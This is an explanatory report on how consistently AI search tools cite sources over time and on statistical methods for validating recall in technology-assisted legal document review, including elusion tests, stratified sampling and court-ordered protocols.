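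A comparison over time has to allow for how much answers vary within a single day. If two answers on the same day share 66% of their sources and two answers a week apart share 62%, only the drop of four percentage points needs explaining. One unusual day can also exaggerate a trend. Agreement between AI Overviews fell by about one percentage point for each day between requests, but roughly two-thirds of that decline disappeared once the analysis allowed for the first day being unusual.

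Other products vary more. In Chen and Koudas's tests, two runs of GPT-5.4 nano on the same day shared 15% of their combined cited pages. For comparison, two answers that each cite three pages and have one in common would share 20%. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) repeated a set of queries on a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI. For one query, 21 of the 22 original references reappeared, but for another, only 13 of 38 did. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that citation consistency depended mainly on the platform and hardly at all on the number of sources cited in an answer.

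Some of this variation begins before the search. GPT-5.4 nano reworded each question in each run, and its queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. Sources also change over longer periods. Chen and Koudas compared which pages of a website were cited most in different two-week windows. For OpenAI's model, 40% of the variation in citations between pages carried over to the next window, but only 14% did ten weeks later.

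Models can reach the same conclusion from different sources. Chen and Koudas tested the effect of sources by asking models to rank products and comparing the rankings from identical prompts. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For OpenAI's model, agreement was 0.75 when the prompt contained fixed product descriptions and 0.56 when the model searched for its own evidence. For Gemini, the figures were 0.89 and 0.76. Changes in the evidence therefore probably explain some of the inconsistency. But the fixed descriptions were also short and uniform, which may have made the products easier to rank consistently. OpenAI's model was also less consistent when it answered from memory than when it searched, with agreement of 0.51.

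### Reddit's disappearing citations

Sometimes a source's share of citations changes far too much for random variation to explain. In *Invisible Source Skew*, an article in the law and security publication Lawfare, Klonick and DiResta (2026) describe two sudden drops in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit. Their title refers to routine product decisions changing what people read, with little chance that the public will notice.

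They report that the first drop, in September 2025, took Reddit from roughly 10% of ChatGPT's citations to around 2%. The starting figure matches data from that summer in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)*, which put Reddit above 10%. Estimates of the later figure vary by tracking company. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) gives 1.2% for mid-September to mid-October, based on data from the marketing company Profound. Another tracking company, Promptwatch, had 3.2% for September.

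Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) has the most detailed data on this drop. The company checked 230,000 prompts every week for 13 weeks and found that the share of ChatGPT answers citing Reddit fell from nearly 60% in early August to about 10% by mid-September. The starting figure of 60% of answers is compatible with a starting share of 10% of citations. If answers average six citations and 60% of answers include one link to Reddit, then Reddit receives one citation in ten.

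A popular explanation for Reddit's decline in ChatGPT's answers was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. If ChatGPT's search data came from such tools, it would have lost many lower-ranked Reddit threads. Semrush doubts that this was the main cause, because only 34% of Reddit's Google rankings were in positions 21 to 100, while its presence in ChatGPT's answers fell by more than 80%. That argument is suggestive at best, since ChatGPT may have relied on lower-ranked results more than ordinary searches do. Wikipedia's presence in ChatGPT's answers also fell, from about 55% to less than 20%, with no comparable fall in Perplexity or Google's AI Mode, so the cause was probably in ChatGPT or its search suppliers rather than at Reddit.

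The second drop came in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported Promptwatch data in which Reddit's share fell from an average of 3.83% from July 18 to August 7 to 0.52% from August 14 to 17. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection might be responsible. But Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026), based on a separate set of prompts, found an 89% fall in the week to August 16, which makes a fault at Promptwatch much less likely. Reddit's citations fell less in Google's products over the same period, by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode.

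It is still unclear why ChatGPT began citing Reddit less. On August 8, Promptwatch measured a jump in the share of ChatGPT's search queries restricted to a single website, from 0.37% to 16.8%. Reddit's share of citations began to fall that day, but Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* notes that the steeper fall came six days later. The search marketing company Dejan collected 196,692 queries from OpenAI's API and found no change on August 8. Dejan attributes the difference to the kinds of prompts used. ChatGPT may also search differently from the API, in which case audits of the API could miss changes that affect ordinary users.

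Reddit may have dropped out of ChatGPT's citations because ChatGPT stopped retrieving it, or ChatGPT may still read Reddit and cite other pages. In Chen and Koudas's tests, OpenAI's model often consulted Reddit threads but seldom cited them. At the same rank, the odds of citing a Reddit thread were less than a third of those for other pages. None of the trackers reported whether ChatGPT's conclusions changed when the citations did.

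### Stale and deleted sources

A source can also keep its influence after it stops being reliable. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared not to have updated any article since April 24, 2026. By one estimate, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. That count doesn't show how many of the answers citing Grokipedia were out of date, or whether the models had checked it against newer pages.

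Outsiders can get clearer evidence about retrieval by publishing documents themselves. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers put 27 articles online and queried ten AI search platforms about them every day for 15 days. They deleted all the articles after the measurements on day 11. Over the remaining four days, citations fell but didn't disappear, and Doubao, a Chinese assistant, still cited deleted articles about a concept the researchers had invented. The models are unlikely to have learned this concept in training, so the result can be attributed to retrieval, probably from cached copies or an outdated index.

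## How legal document review measures what it missed

A party searching its own files for a lawsuit has the whole collection, so it can estimate how many relevant documents its search missed. Outsiders who audit a commercial search product can't do this, because they can't examine the documents it did not return.

The need for such estimates was clear by 1985, when David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of keyword searching on real documents. Experienced legal searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*.

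Having people read everything isn't a reliable alternative. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reported that human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents, and argued that technology-assisted review (TAR) could do better with less work. Early TAR systems learned from one set of labelled documents and then classified the rest. In continuous active learning, now probably the most common form, people read the highest-ranked documents first and the software retrains on their decisions and re-ranks the rest, repeating this until few relevant documents turn up. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three training methods on eight review tasks and found that continuous active learning achieved higher recall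 with less reading.

Such a review leaves three groups of documents: those that people read and coded relevant, those they read and coded not relevant, and those nobody read. Either of the last two groups can contain relevant documents that the review missed.

### The elusion test

An elusion test samples only the documents that nobody read. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, describes the first five of these steps, and lawyers often add the sixth.

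1. The team pauses the review and picks a cutoff in the ranking. Unread documents below it form the excluded pool.
2. It chooses a confidence level and a margin of error, which determine the sample size.
3. The software draws that many documents at random from the excluded pool, and reviewers label each one.
4. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.
5. Multiplying that rate by the size of the excluded pool gives the estimated number of missed documents.
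6. Dividing the number of documents coded relevant by that number plus the estimated misses gives an estimate of recall.

A sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that sample size among lawyers. In a pool of 900,000 documents, two percentage points is still 18,000 documents.

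Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. A review selects 100,000 documents, including 5,000 of the relevant ones, and excludes the other 900,000. Then

elusion rate = 5,000 ÷ 900,000 = 0.56%

recall = 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50%

If the review had excluded the same number of documents but found no relevant ones, the elusion rate would still have been only 1.1%. The rate is therefore uninformative unless the reader also knows the collection's richness or how many relevant documents the review found.

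Chance adds further uncertainty. A sample of 2,399 documents from this excluded pool would contain about 13 relevant ones on average, and ordinary variation in that count would put the recall estimate between roughly 39% and 68%. A sample of 300 would contain no relevant documents about 19% of the time, and the formula would then give a recall of 100%.

A larger sample reduces that uncertainty but doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes, because the recall formula treats every earlier human decision as correct. If a reviewer read a damaging email and coded it not relevant, the email isn't in the excluded pool, so no elusion sample can include it. Relativity tells users that its validation tool "does not check for human error" and recommends separate quality checks.

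### Sampling the whole collection

A random sample of the whole collection can catch those errors. The team draws documents regardless of what happened to them in the review, and someone who doesn't know the earlier decisions labels them all. Estimated recall is the share of relevant documents in the sample that the review had found. If the review had found 30 of the sample's 40 relevant documents, estimated recall is 75%.

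This works only if the assessor rereads documents that reviewers have already coded. Relativity recommends its "Elusion with Recall" option over the basic elusion test. The option samples from all documents in the project, but it treats existing codes as correct and doesn't show coded documents to reviewers again. It gives a useful estimate of richness, but it can't find relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

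The sample also has to come from the unfiltered collection. Legal teams often use keywords to shrink a collection before TAR begins. If the keywords keep 50% of the relevant documents and TAR finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%, but a sample taken after the keyword step would give an estimate of 70%.

The main drawback is the amount of labelling required. According to Yang and colleagues, estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. In the collection above, where 1% of the documents are relevant, reviewers would have to label about 38,500 documents to find that many.

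To save work, some teams estimate the total number of relevant documents from an initial sample, then review until they have found the target share of that total. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this the countdown method and consider it seriously flawed. If the sample overestimates the total, the team may read the entire collection without reaching its target. If it underestimates the total, the team may stop too early, and calculated recall can exceed 100%.

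An early richness estimate can also make a later result look more precise than it is. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, of which an estimated 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 from the excluded pool, which gives a recall of 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the figure of 10,000 were exact, when that figure also comes from a sample.

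### Stratified validation

Stratified validation samples each of the three groups separately and combines the results. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, gives a worked example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence. His sample sizes follow a 2018 court order that Grossman wrote as special master in an antitrust case.

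| | Coded relevant | Coded not relevant | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated relevant | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

Each figure in the last row is the share of the sample that was relevant multiplied by the size of the group. For the first group, 450 ÷ 500 × 250,000 = 225,000. (Forrest's own table gives the total as 530,000, which is an addition error. The article's recall calculation correctly uses 605,000.)

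A team that sampled only the unread documents would accept all 250,000 documents coded relevant and add the 80,000 estimated misses:

recall from the elusion sample alone = 250,000 ÷ 330,000 = 76%

recall from all three groups = 225,000 ÷ 605,000 = 37%

Nearly all of the difference comes from the second group. Correcting only the first would lower recall from 76% to 74%. The drop to 37% depends on Forrest's assumption that 40% of the documents reviewers rejected were relevant, which would be an extremely high error rate. If only 5% were relevant, recall would be 66%. The example shows how wrong an elusion-only estimate can be, but it isn't evidence of how wrong such estimates usually are.

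Unlike a simple random sample, a stratified sample lets a team draw more documents from the groups where errors matter most. A simple sample of 3,000 from Forrest's collection would include only about 150 documents coded relevant and 450 coded not relevant, and the other 2,400 would come from the unread group. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, recommend the simple sample for most cases because it is easier to design and analyze. Either design can detect reviewers' mistakes if the assessor works blind.

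### Two tests of the same reviews

The best direct comparison of technology-assisted review (TAR) tools comes from a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), ten experienced barristers used two TAR tools to search 169,000 documents for material on ten broad subjects. One was an open-source version of continuous active learning developed by Cormack and Grossman, who co-wrote the paper. The other came from a leading commercial provider, unnamed in the paper, which Forrest identifies as Relativity.

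They estimated the commercial tool's recall with an elusion test. The original reviewers labelled the test sample, and independent reviewers then labelled it again. For six subjects, an independent assessor also labelled a stratified sample without knowing the earlier decisions.

| Subject | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewers | Stratified test |
|---|---|---|---|
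| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave a figure 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified test for five of the six subjects. For Subject 4, the elusion test's figure was 14 points lower.

O'Halloran and colleagues blame this partly on the reviewers' incentives. People who label an elusion sample usually know that it isn't supposed to contain relevant documents, and each one they find delays the end of the job. This is a plausible source of bias, but probably not the main one, judging by the table. Estimates from the elusion tests averaged about 70% with the original reviewers and 69% with independent reviewers, who had no stake in the result, compared with 52% for the stratified test. For three subjects, the independent reviewers' estimates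 were higher than the original reviewers'.

Elusion estimates are also very sensitive to a few relevance decisions. For subject 9, two sets of reviewers labelled the same sample, and their labels gave recall estimates of 91% and 40%. If the sample had the usual size of about 2,400, the first set would have found about two relevant documents and the second about 24.

The other tool's results provide a partial check. Reviewers using the commercial tool coded about 13,200 documents as relevant to subject 1. If that was 94% of the total, there were about 14,000 relevant documents, yet reviewers using the continuous active learning tool found about 19,300. Some of the difference may reflect a looser standard for relevance. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues note in a companion paper, *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, that reviewers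 who saw a higher proportion of relevant documents seemed more willing to mark borderline ones relevant.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Harbison and colleagues report different results for the same stratified tests, including 73% instead of 65% for subject 1 and 88% instead of 69% for subject 3. On those figures, the elusion test was only one point too high for subject 3. O'Halloran and colleagues also print a formula that adds up relevant documents across samples but shows no weights for the size of each group, which a stratified estimate needs. They call for lawyers to immediately stop using elusion tests. The evidence is good enough to reject an elusion test as the only check on a review, but it comes from one case and can't be used to correct elusion tests in general.

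### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper by Robert Keeling, Ray Mangum, Eli Nelson and Kevin Reiss. It compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. To count as relevant, a document had to show compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

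In one review, 24 contract reviewers used Relativity's active learning software. In the other, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool, which labelled every document. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the first review took 1,123 hours of human work and the second took 18.

The active learning software reported 100% recall because its elusion sample contained no relevant documents. The researchers then had a subject expert label a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions. The expert marked 73 as relevant. The contract reviewers had found 47 of these (64%), and aiR had found 64 (88%).

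In a passage that ACEDS quotes, the working paper says the 100% and 64% figures "are not contradictory" because the elusion sample covered only what the algorithm had discarded. According to a later analysis by Cormack and Grossman, the software had put about 97% of the expert's relevant documents in front of the contract reviewers, so only about two of the 26 they failed to find were in the excluded pool. Reviewers had read the other 24 or so and coded them not relevant. The elusion test's 100% figure was therefore close to the software's actual recall but far above the 64% recall of the whole review.

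This kind of error can also compound, because the software learns from each human decision. When reviewers reject a relevant document, the software may rank similar documents lower.

The 64% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 75%, so sampling error can't explain the gap. But the figure depends on a single expert's judgment. When the researchers later showed the expert aiR's reasoning for 151 close calls, the expert changed ten labels from not relevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. Cameron points out that, if those ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. However, nobody checked whether aiR's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive, and the researchers didn't test whether reading it could also lead the expert to reject documents already marked relevant.

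Several of those involved had commercial interests in the result. Relativity makes both tools, and its promotional page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, presents the study as independent evidence for aiR. Keeling wrote about the results on Relativity's blog in *Results Are In*. The review company Cimplifi says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that it supported the study as a "neutral participant". These interests give more reason to doubt the claim that aiR beat active learning than the finding about elusion, which exposes a weakness in how customers use one of Relativity's products.

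### How much depends on the assessor

Redgrave shared its data with Cormack and Grossman (2026), whose *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* disputes the comparison between the two tools. The active learning result counted only documents that the software selected and a contract reviewer also coded relevant. The aiR result did not require a reviewer's agreement. Cormack and Grossman therefore recalculated recall for both tools with and without that requirement.

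| Who makes the final decision | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software alone | 97.2% | 88% |

The contract reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. Any tool whose selections they filtered would therefore score at most about 66% by the expert's standard, however well it ranked documents.

The second row makes active learning look more useful than it would be in practice. It counts all 34,409 documents that the software showed reviewers, more than three-quarters of the collection. Only about 9% of those would be relevant, compared with 29% of the documents that aiR selected. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using active learning this way would probably cost too much. Still, the table shows that the original 88% and 64% came from different tasks.

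Their stronger evidence comes from S-CAL, a method they developed about a decade ago. It learns from a weighted random sample, here 2,000 documents labelled by the contract reviewers, and then ranks the whole collection. Its recall roughly matched aiR's at both cutoffs aiR offers, and S-CAL also lets the user choose others. Once the documents had been converted to numbers, training and running S-CAL took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. But labelling 2,000 documents at the average pace of the study's reviewers would take about 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 for aiR. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in this comparison too, since they created the methods that did well in it.

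They also measured how far different assessors agreed, using the overlap between their choices:

overlap = documents both marked relevant ÷ documents at least one marked relevant

The expert and the contract reviewers had an overlap of only 0.32, which simple percentage agreement would hide. Based on the published figures, they agreed on about 90% of the 1,000 sampled documents, mostly because both rejected the many irrelevant ones.

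An overlap of 0.32 isn't unusual. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier comparisons of professional reviewers in which the overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.81. Under its stricter setting, aiR had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, higher than S-CAL's 0.36. The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so this is weak evidence that aiR was better, but it suggests that a generative model can apply an expert's standard at least as consistently as contract reviewers do. The opioid litigation was heavily publicized, so aiR may do less well on an obscure dispute.

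In the Irish project, Harbison and colleagues gave pairs of barristers the same briefing and some of the same documents. Agreement ranged from 56% to 97% depending on the subject, and the lawyers who checked the barristers' work disagreed with them about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Many disagreements were large. On one subject, where the barristers rated relevance on a four-point scale, their ratings differed by at least two points for a fifth of the documents.

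Recall is more trustworthy for comparing systems than for grading a single one, because a figure such as 80% depends heavily on who judged the documents. If the same blind assessor judges the output of two systems, an unusually strict or lenient standard affects both. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) likewise consider recall estimates valid only if the assessments are independent of the review, and most useful for comparing methods.

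### Deciding when to stop

Teams that use continuous active learning have to decide when to stop reading, and many use a simple rule based on recent batches. The Irish reviewers were supposed to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. At that point, finding one more relevant document means reading at least 20, which may not be worth the cost. But the rule doesn't estimate recall, and it depends on the reviewers' standards for relevance. In one four-person review that Harbison and colleagues describe, the share of documents one barrister marked relevant fell to 3% by the ninth recorded batch. Another, working from the same ranking, was still marking 86% relevant twelve batches later.

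Other teams keep reviewing until an elusion test gives a good result. If the test fails, they add the sample to the training data, continue reviewing and test again. Lewis and colleagues show that this biases the result, because the team is more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes recall look too high. In the earlier example, a sample of 300 had a 19% chance of containing no relevant documents even though recall was only 50%. A team that made no further progress but ran the test five times would have a 65% chance of passing at least once.

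Their solution is to choose the stopping point before the review begins. The team labels random documents until it has a certain number of relevant ones, and then hides those labels from the reviewers. It stops when the review has independently found enough of those documents. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the requirements are:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find |
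|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

The first row is easy to check. If recall were exactly 80%, the probability that the review had found all 14 would be 0.8 to the 14th power, or about 4.4%. Finding all of them is therefore good evidence that recall is higher.

A small sample costs little to label but can make the review expensive, because the team may have to read a huge number of documents to find the last of the 14. In one of Lewis and colleagues' simulated reviews, the highest cost in 100 trials was 14 times greater with a sample of 14 than with a sample of 30. The guarantee also assumes that the sample's labels are correct, and with a sample of 14, one document wrongly labelled relevant could keep the review going almost indefinitely. Lewis worked for a company that sells review software, but reviewers can use the rule with any product.

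Researchers who screen studies for systematic reviews face the same decision, usually with smaller collections and higher recall targets. Yang and colleagues describe a test for this purpose based on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of drawing a certain number of relevant items from a finite collection without putting any back. The team first screens documents in ranked order until it seems to have found nearly everything, then screens the rest in random order. It calculates

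p = probability of finding k or fewer relevant documents in n random draws, if K of the N remaining documents are relevant

Here k is the number of relevant documents found in the random draws, and K is the smallest number that could have remained if the review had missed its recall target. If p falls below 5%, the team can reject the hypothesis that it missed the target, and can stop reviewing.

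Suppose a team has screened 1,000 of 2,000 studies, found 95 relevant ones and wants 95% recall. If it has missed that target, there are more than 100 relevant studies in total, so at least six remain among the other 1,000. The chance that the first random draw misses all six is 994 ÷ 1,000, the chance that the second also misses them is 993 ÷ 999, and so on. The product of these fractions falls below 5% after 393 draws, so the team can stop if it reads 393 more studies without finding a relevant one. If it finds one, it has to read more. Recalculating p after every study would bring back some of the bias from repeated testing.

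A quicker version skips the random phase and treats the most recently screened documents as a random sample. This is normally cautious, because a working ranker should find more relevant documents than random selection would. But if the remaining relevant documents use vocabulary the software hasn't learned to recognize, it will rank them near the bottom. The recent batches will then contain almost nothing relevant, and the team can meet the test's criterion for stopping while a whole category of evidence remains unread.

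## Negotiated and court-ordered validation protocols

In an American lawsuit, the party that holds the documents searches them, but its opponent suffers most of the harm from anything the search misses. A more thorough search costs the searching party more money and may uncover evidence against it, and the opponent can't search the files to check. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry, while Rule 26(b)(1) limits the search to what is proportional to the needs of the case. A judge who doubts that a search was adequate can order more searching or make the party disclose how it searched.

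Both sides can therefore gain from agreeing on a test before the review begins. The requesting party gets evidence about missed documents, and the producing party is less likely to have to redo an expensive review. But agreement is often hard to reach. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a template for such agreements, attributes this to a lack of trust. A producing party that adopts TAR has to defend positions that nobody would question in a manual review, such as keeping irrelevant documents private. A requesting party that asks for basic evidence that the software works may have to go to court to get it.

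### What a protocol fixes in advance

A complete recent example comes from an antitrust case against Zelis and several large health insurers. The two sides disagreed about which kinds of TAR to allow and how to validate the search terms and the TAR results. They settled these disputes in July 2026 and asked the court to approve their agreement, which they attached to a *Joint Progress Report* (2026).

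| Issue | What the Zelis agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Collection | Agreed sources and dates; people review files that the software can't read, such as video |
| Keyword culling | The producing party may first filter documents with agreed or court-ordered search terms |
| Training | Lawyers familiar with the case train the software |
| Stopping point | Not before the last three or four batches (at least 1,000 documents) are at most 10% to 15% relevant |
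| Samples | 400 documents coded relevant, 400 coded not relevant and 1,200 never read |
| Assessor | One or more lawyers who know the case but can't see the earlier decisions |
| Recall formula | Estimated relevant documents found ÷ estimated total in all three groups |
| Disclosure | The recall calculation, the missed documents in the samples and the relevant documents in the last two batches |
| Poor result | Below 70% recall, more review and a new sample; if 70% seems out of reach, negotiation |

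Lewis and colleagues showed that a party that keeps testing until it passes may eventually succeed because of a lucky sample. The Zelis agreement reduces this risk because reaching 70% recall creates only a presumption that the review is adequate. The parties also have to consider how many documents the review missed and how important those documents are.

Blind labelling prevents the assessor from guessing which documents are supposed to be irrelevant, but the assessor still works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. If the producing party's lawyers interpret a request too narrowly, they may reject the same documents both times, which would make the recall estimate too high.

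### The Broiler Chicken order

The Zelis test closely follows one from a 2018 antitrust case about the chicken industry. The court had appointed Grossman as special master, an outside specialist who helps manage a case, and she signed the *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018).

Once a producing party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it draws random samples of 500 documents coded relevant, 500 that people coded not relevant, and 2,000 that TAR excluded from human review. It mixes the samples together without marking which one each document came from. A lawyer familiar with the case then labels every document. The party scales up the results for each group to estimate recall, as in Forrest's example, which uses the same sample sizes.

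The producing party then gives its opponent and the special master the calculation, a copy of each missed relevant document that isn't privileged (legally protected from disclosure), and a table showing the group and new label of every document in the sample. The opponent can then see whether the software or the reviewers missed more relevant documents. It doesn't receive copies of the documents the assessor marked irrelevant, so it can't check whether the assessor marked too many that way.

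The order sets no automatic pass mark. Under it, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure can be acceptable and a higher one inadequate, depending on what the review missed. For example, a review with 80% recall might still miss the one email that proves the case, while the documents missed at 65% might be mostly near-duplicates. The review continues if the excluded documents still include a substantial number of relevant ones that are neither marginal nor duplicative. The special master settles any disagreement, subject to the court.

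At the pace of the contract reviewers in the Redgrave study, labelling 3,000 documents would take roughly 75 to 100 hours, and a lawyer who knows the case would probably cost more per hour than a contract reviewer. The extra work is minor in a review of millions of documents but burdensome in a small case, so the order lets a party ask for smaller samples. The Zelis parties chose 2,000 documents in total. Reducing the never-read sample from 2,000 to 1,200 widens the margin of error for that group by about 29%.

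### The Uber order

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted a more intrusive test in the litigation over passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber (*Pretrial Order No. 9*, entry 345 in case 3:23-md-03084-CRB, filed March 15, 2024).

Forrest's article for ACEDS instead cites entry 524, dated May 3, 2024, under the case number of the Insulin Pricing litigation. That case number must be wrong, because entry numbers rise over time and the article cites an April 2025 Insulin ruling as entry 503. Entry 524 probably belongs to the Uber case and may be the final protocol, which the March order required the parties to file. On April 23, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros dealt with remaining disputes in *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes* (Cisneros, 2024), which is entry 499.

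Forrest, who gave evidence for the plaintiffs, writes that the court rejected an elusion-only proposal and required the Broiler Chicken sample sizes. The March order contains no sample sizes, though they may come from the later entry. It also doesn't reject an elusion-only test, and Uber's own proposal already included results for all three groups of documents.

The court did settle several other disputes, mostly in the plaintiffs' favor. Uber had wanted to pause for validation after two "reasonably sized" batches with 10% or fewer relevant documents. The court adopted the plaintiffs' version, which required consecutive batches of the highest-ranked remaining documents, totalling at least 1,000. It also let the plaintiffs' reviewers label the validation sample themselves, without seeing Uber's decisions. The reviewers could read non-privileged documents Uber considered irrelevant and take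 disagreements to the court. This addresses the main weakness of the Broiler Chicken test, because it can expose an overly narrow definition of relevance.

Uber objected that this gave the plaintiffs too much insight into its search, and that no TAR method was likely to reach the 80% recall they proposed. The court kept 80% as a trigger for discussing further work, but said a result below 70% wouldn't necessarily make the review inadequate. It also rejected the plaintiffs' detailed training procedure. Grossman, this time Uber's expert, had argued that continuous active learning didn't need one.

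Producing parties can be individuals. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a decision that let Uber check samples of plaintiffs' social media activity, partly because the relevance of such material can be subjective.

### The Insulin Pricing ruling

On April 11, 2025, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh rejected an elusion-only proposal in litigation accusing insulin makers and pharmacy benefit managers of inflating prices. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with an elusion sample that excluded documents that had gone through quality control. The plaintiffs wanted samples drawn from all documents subject to TAR. Singh agreed with the plaintiffs and ordered the Broiler Chicken method because the company's approach could make recall calculations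 "opaque and potentially unreliable".

Express Scripts did better on the other issues. Singh refused to set a stopping point in advance and accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall. She also found it too early to decide whether Express Scripts had to reveal which group each missed document came from. The company had to use all its reviewers' decisions for training during most of the review. If it later wanted to use only quality-checked decisions, it had to notify the plaintiffs and, if they objected, wait for a ruling.

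Singh said that she was reluctant to impose an opponent's metrics on a producing party, and that Express Scripts had failed to justify its own metrics on a "limited record". Her decision does not ban elusion tests altogether. In Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes*, the retired judge Andrew Peck describes the ruling as a balance between transparency and a producing party's freedom to choose its method.

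### Why keyword culling often escapes testing

Requesting parties want validation to cover the whole process because each stage can lose documents. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) complain that vendors and commentators want to test only the TAR software and exempt keyword culling and manual review. In their example, three stages that each keep 70% to 80% of the relevant documents result in an overall recall of 42%.

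Producing parties make a similar complaint. If TAR brings extra testing and disclosure, a company can avoid both by using keywords and contract reviewers, even if they miss more relevant documents. The Broiler Chicken order reduces that incentive by requiring tests of manual review as well. A party that doesn't use TAR must sample 2,500 documents that its reviewers coded not relevant and 500 they coded relevant.

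Documents removed by keyword culling are harder to include in the validation test. The Broiler Chicken order treats the collection left after culling as adequate, although it let requesting parties propose a limited number of people whose email would skip the keyword filter. The Zelis agreement allows new negotiations if the search terms appear to be missing relevant material, but it doesn't require a sample of the documents those terms exclude, so its 70% recall threshold doesn't account for relevant documents among them.

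The Uber order goes further. The court allowed keyword culling before TAR, which the plaintiffs had tried to prohibit, but required Uber to validate its search terms by comparable methods. It also told the parties to work out a test of end-to-end recall, defined as the share of the relevant documents in the initial collection that the entire process identified.

The Future Society/IEEE template contains a more detailed test. For keyword culling, the producing party labels 400 documents that the search terms keep and 6,000 that they exclude. The excluded set should contain no more than a tenth as many relevant documents as the retained set, so the keywords must keep at least 91% of all relevant documents. The culling also fails if any missed document in the sample is both important and unique. Validating the later review requires labeling another 3,800 documents, for a total of 10,200. Labeling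 them all would take roughly 250 to 330 hours at the Redgrave reviewers' pace, so end-to-end validation can be a burden.

The choice of measure matters because a search can have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall. EDRM's *November's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) summarizes *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which the parties disputed whether to judge search terms by recall or elusion.

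### Cost and the producer's choice of method

Producing parties often rely on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, an influential source of guidance on electronic evidence. The principle states that they are "best situated" to choose how to search their own files. They know how their employees store and describe information, and they pay for the search. Detailed negotiations also cost money, and sharing irrelevant documents can expose private or commercially sensitive material.

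Research on agreement between assessors supports part of the case against high recall targets. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one expert reviewed a whole collection and another independently graded the result, recall and precision would each be about 65%. A strict 80% recall target may therefore require more agreement than two competent lawyers would reach.

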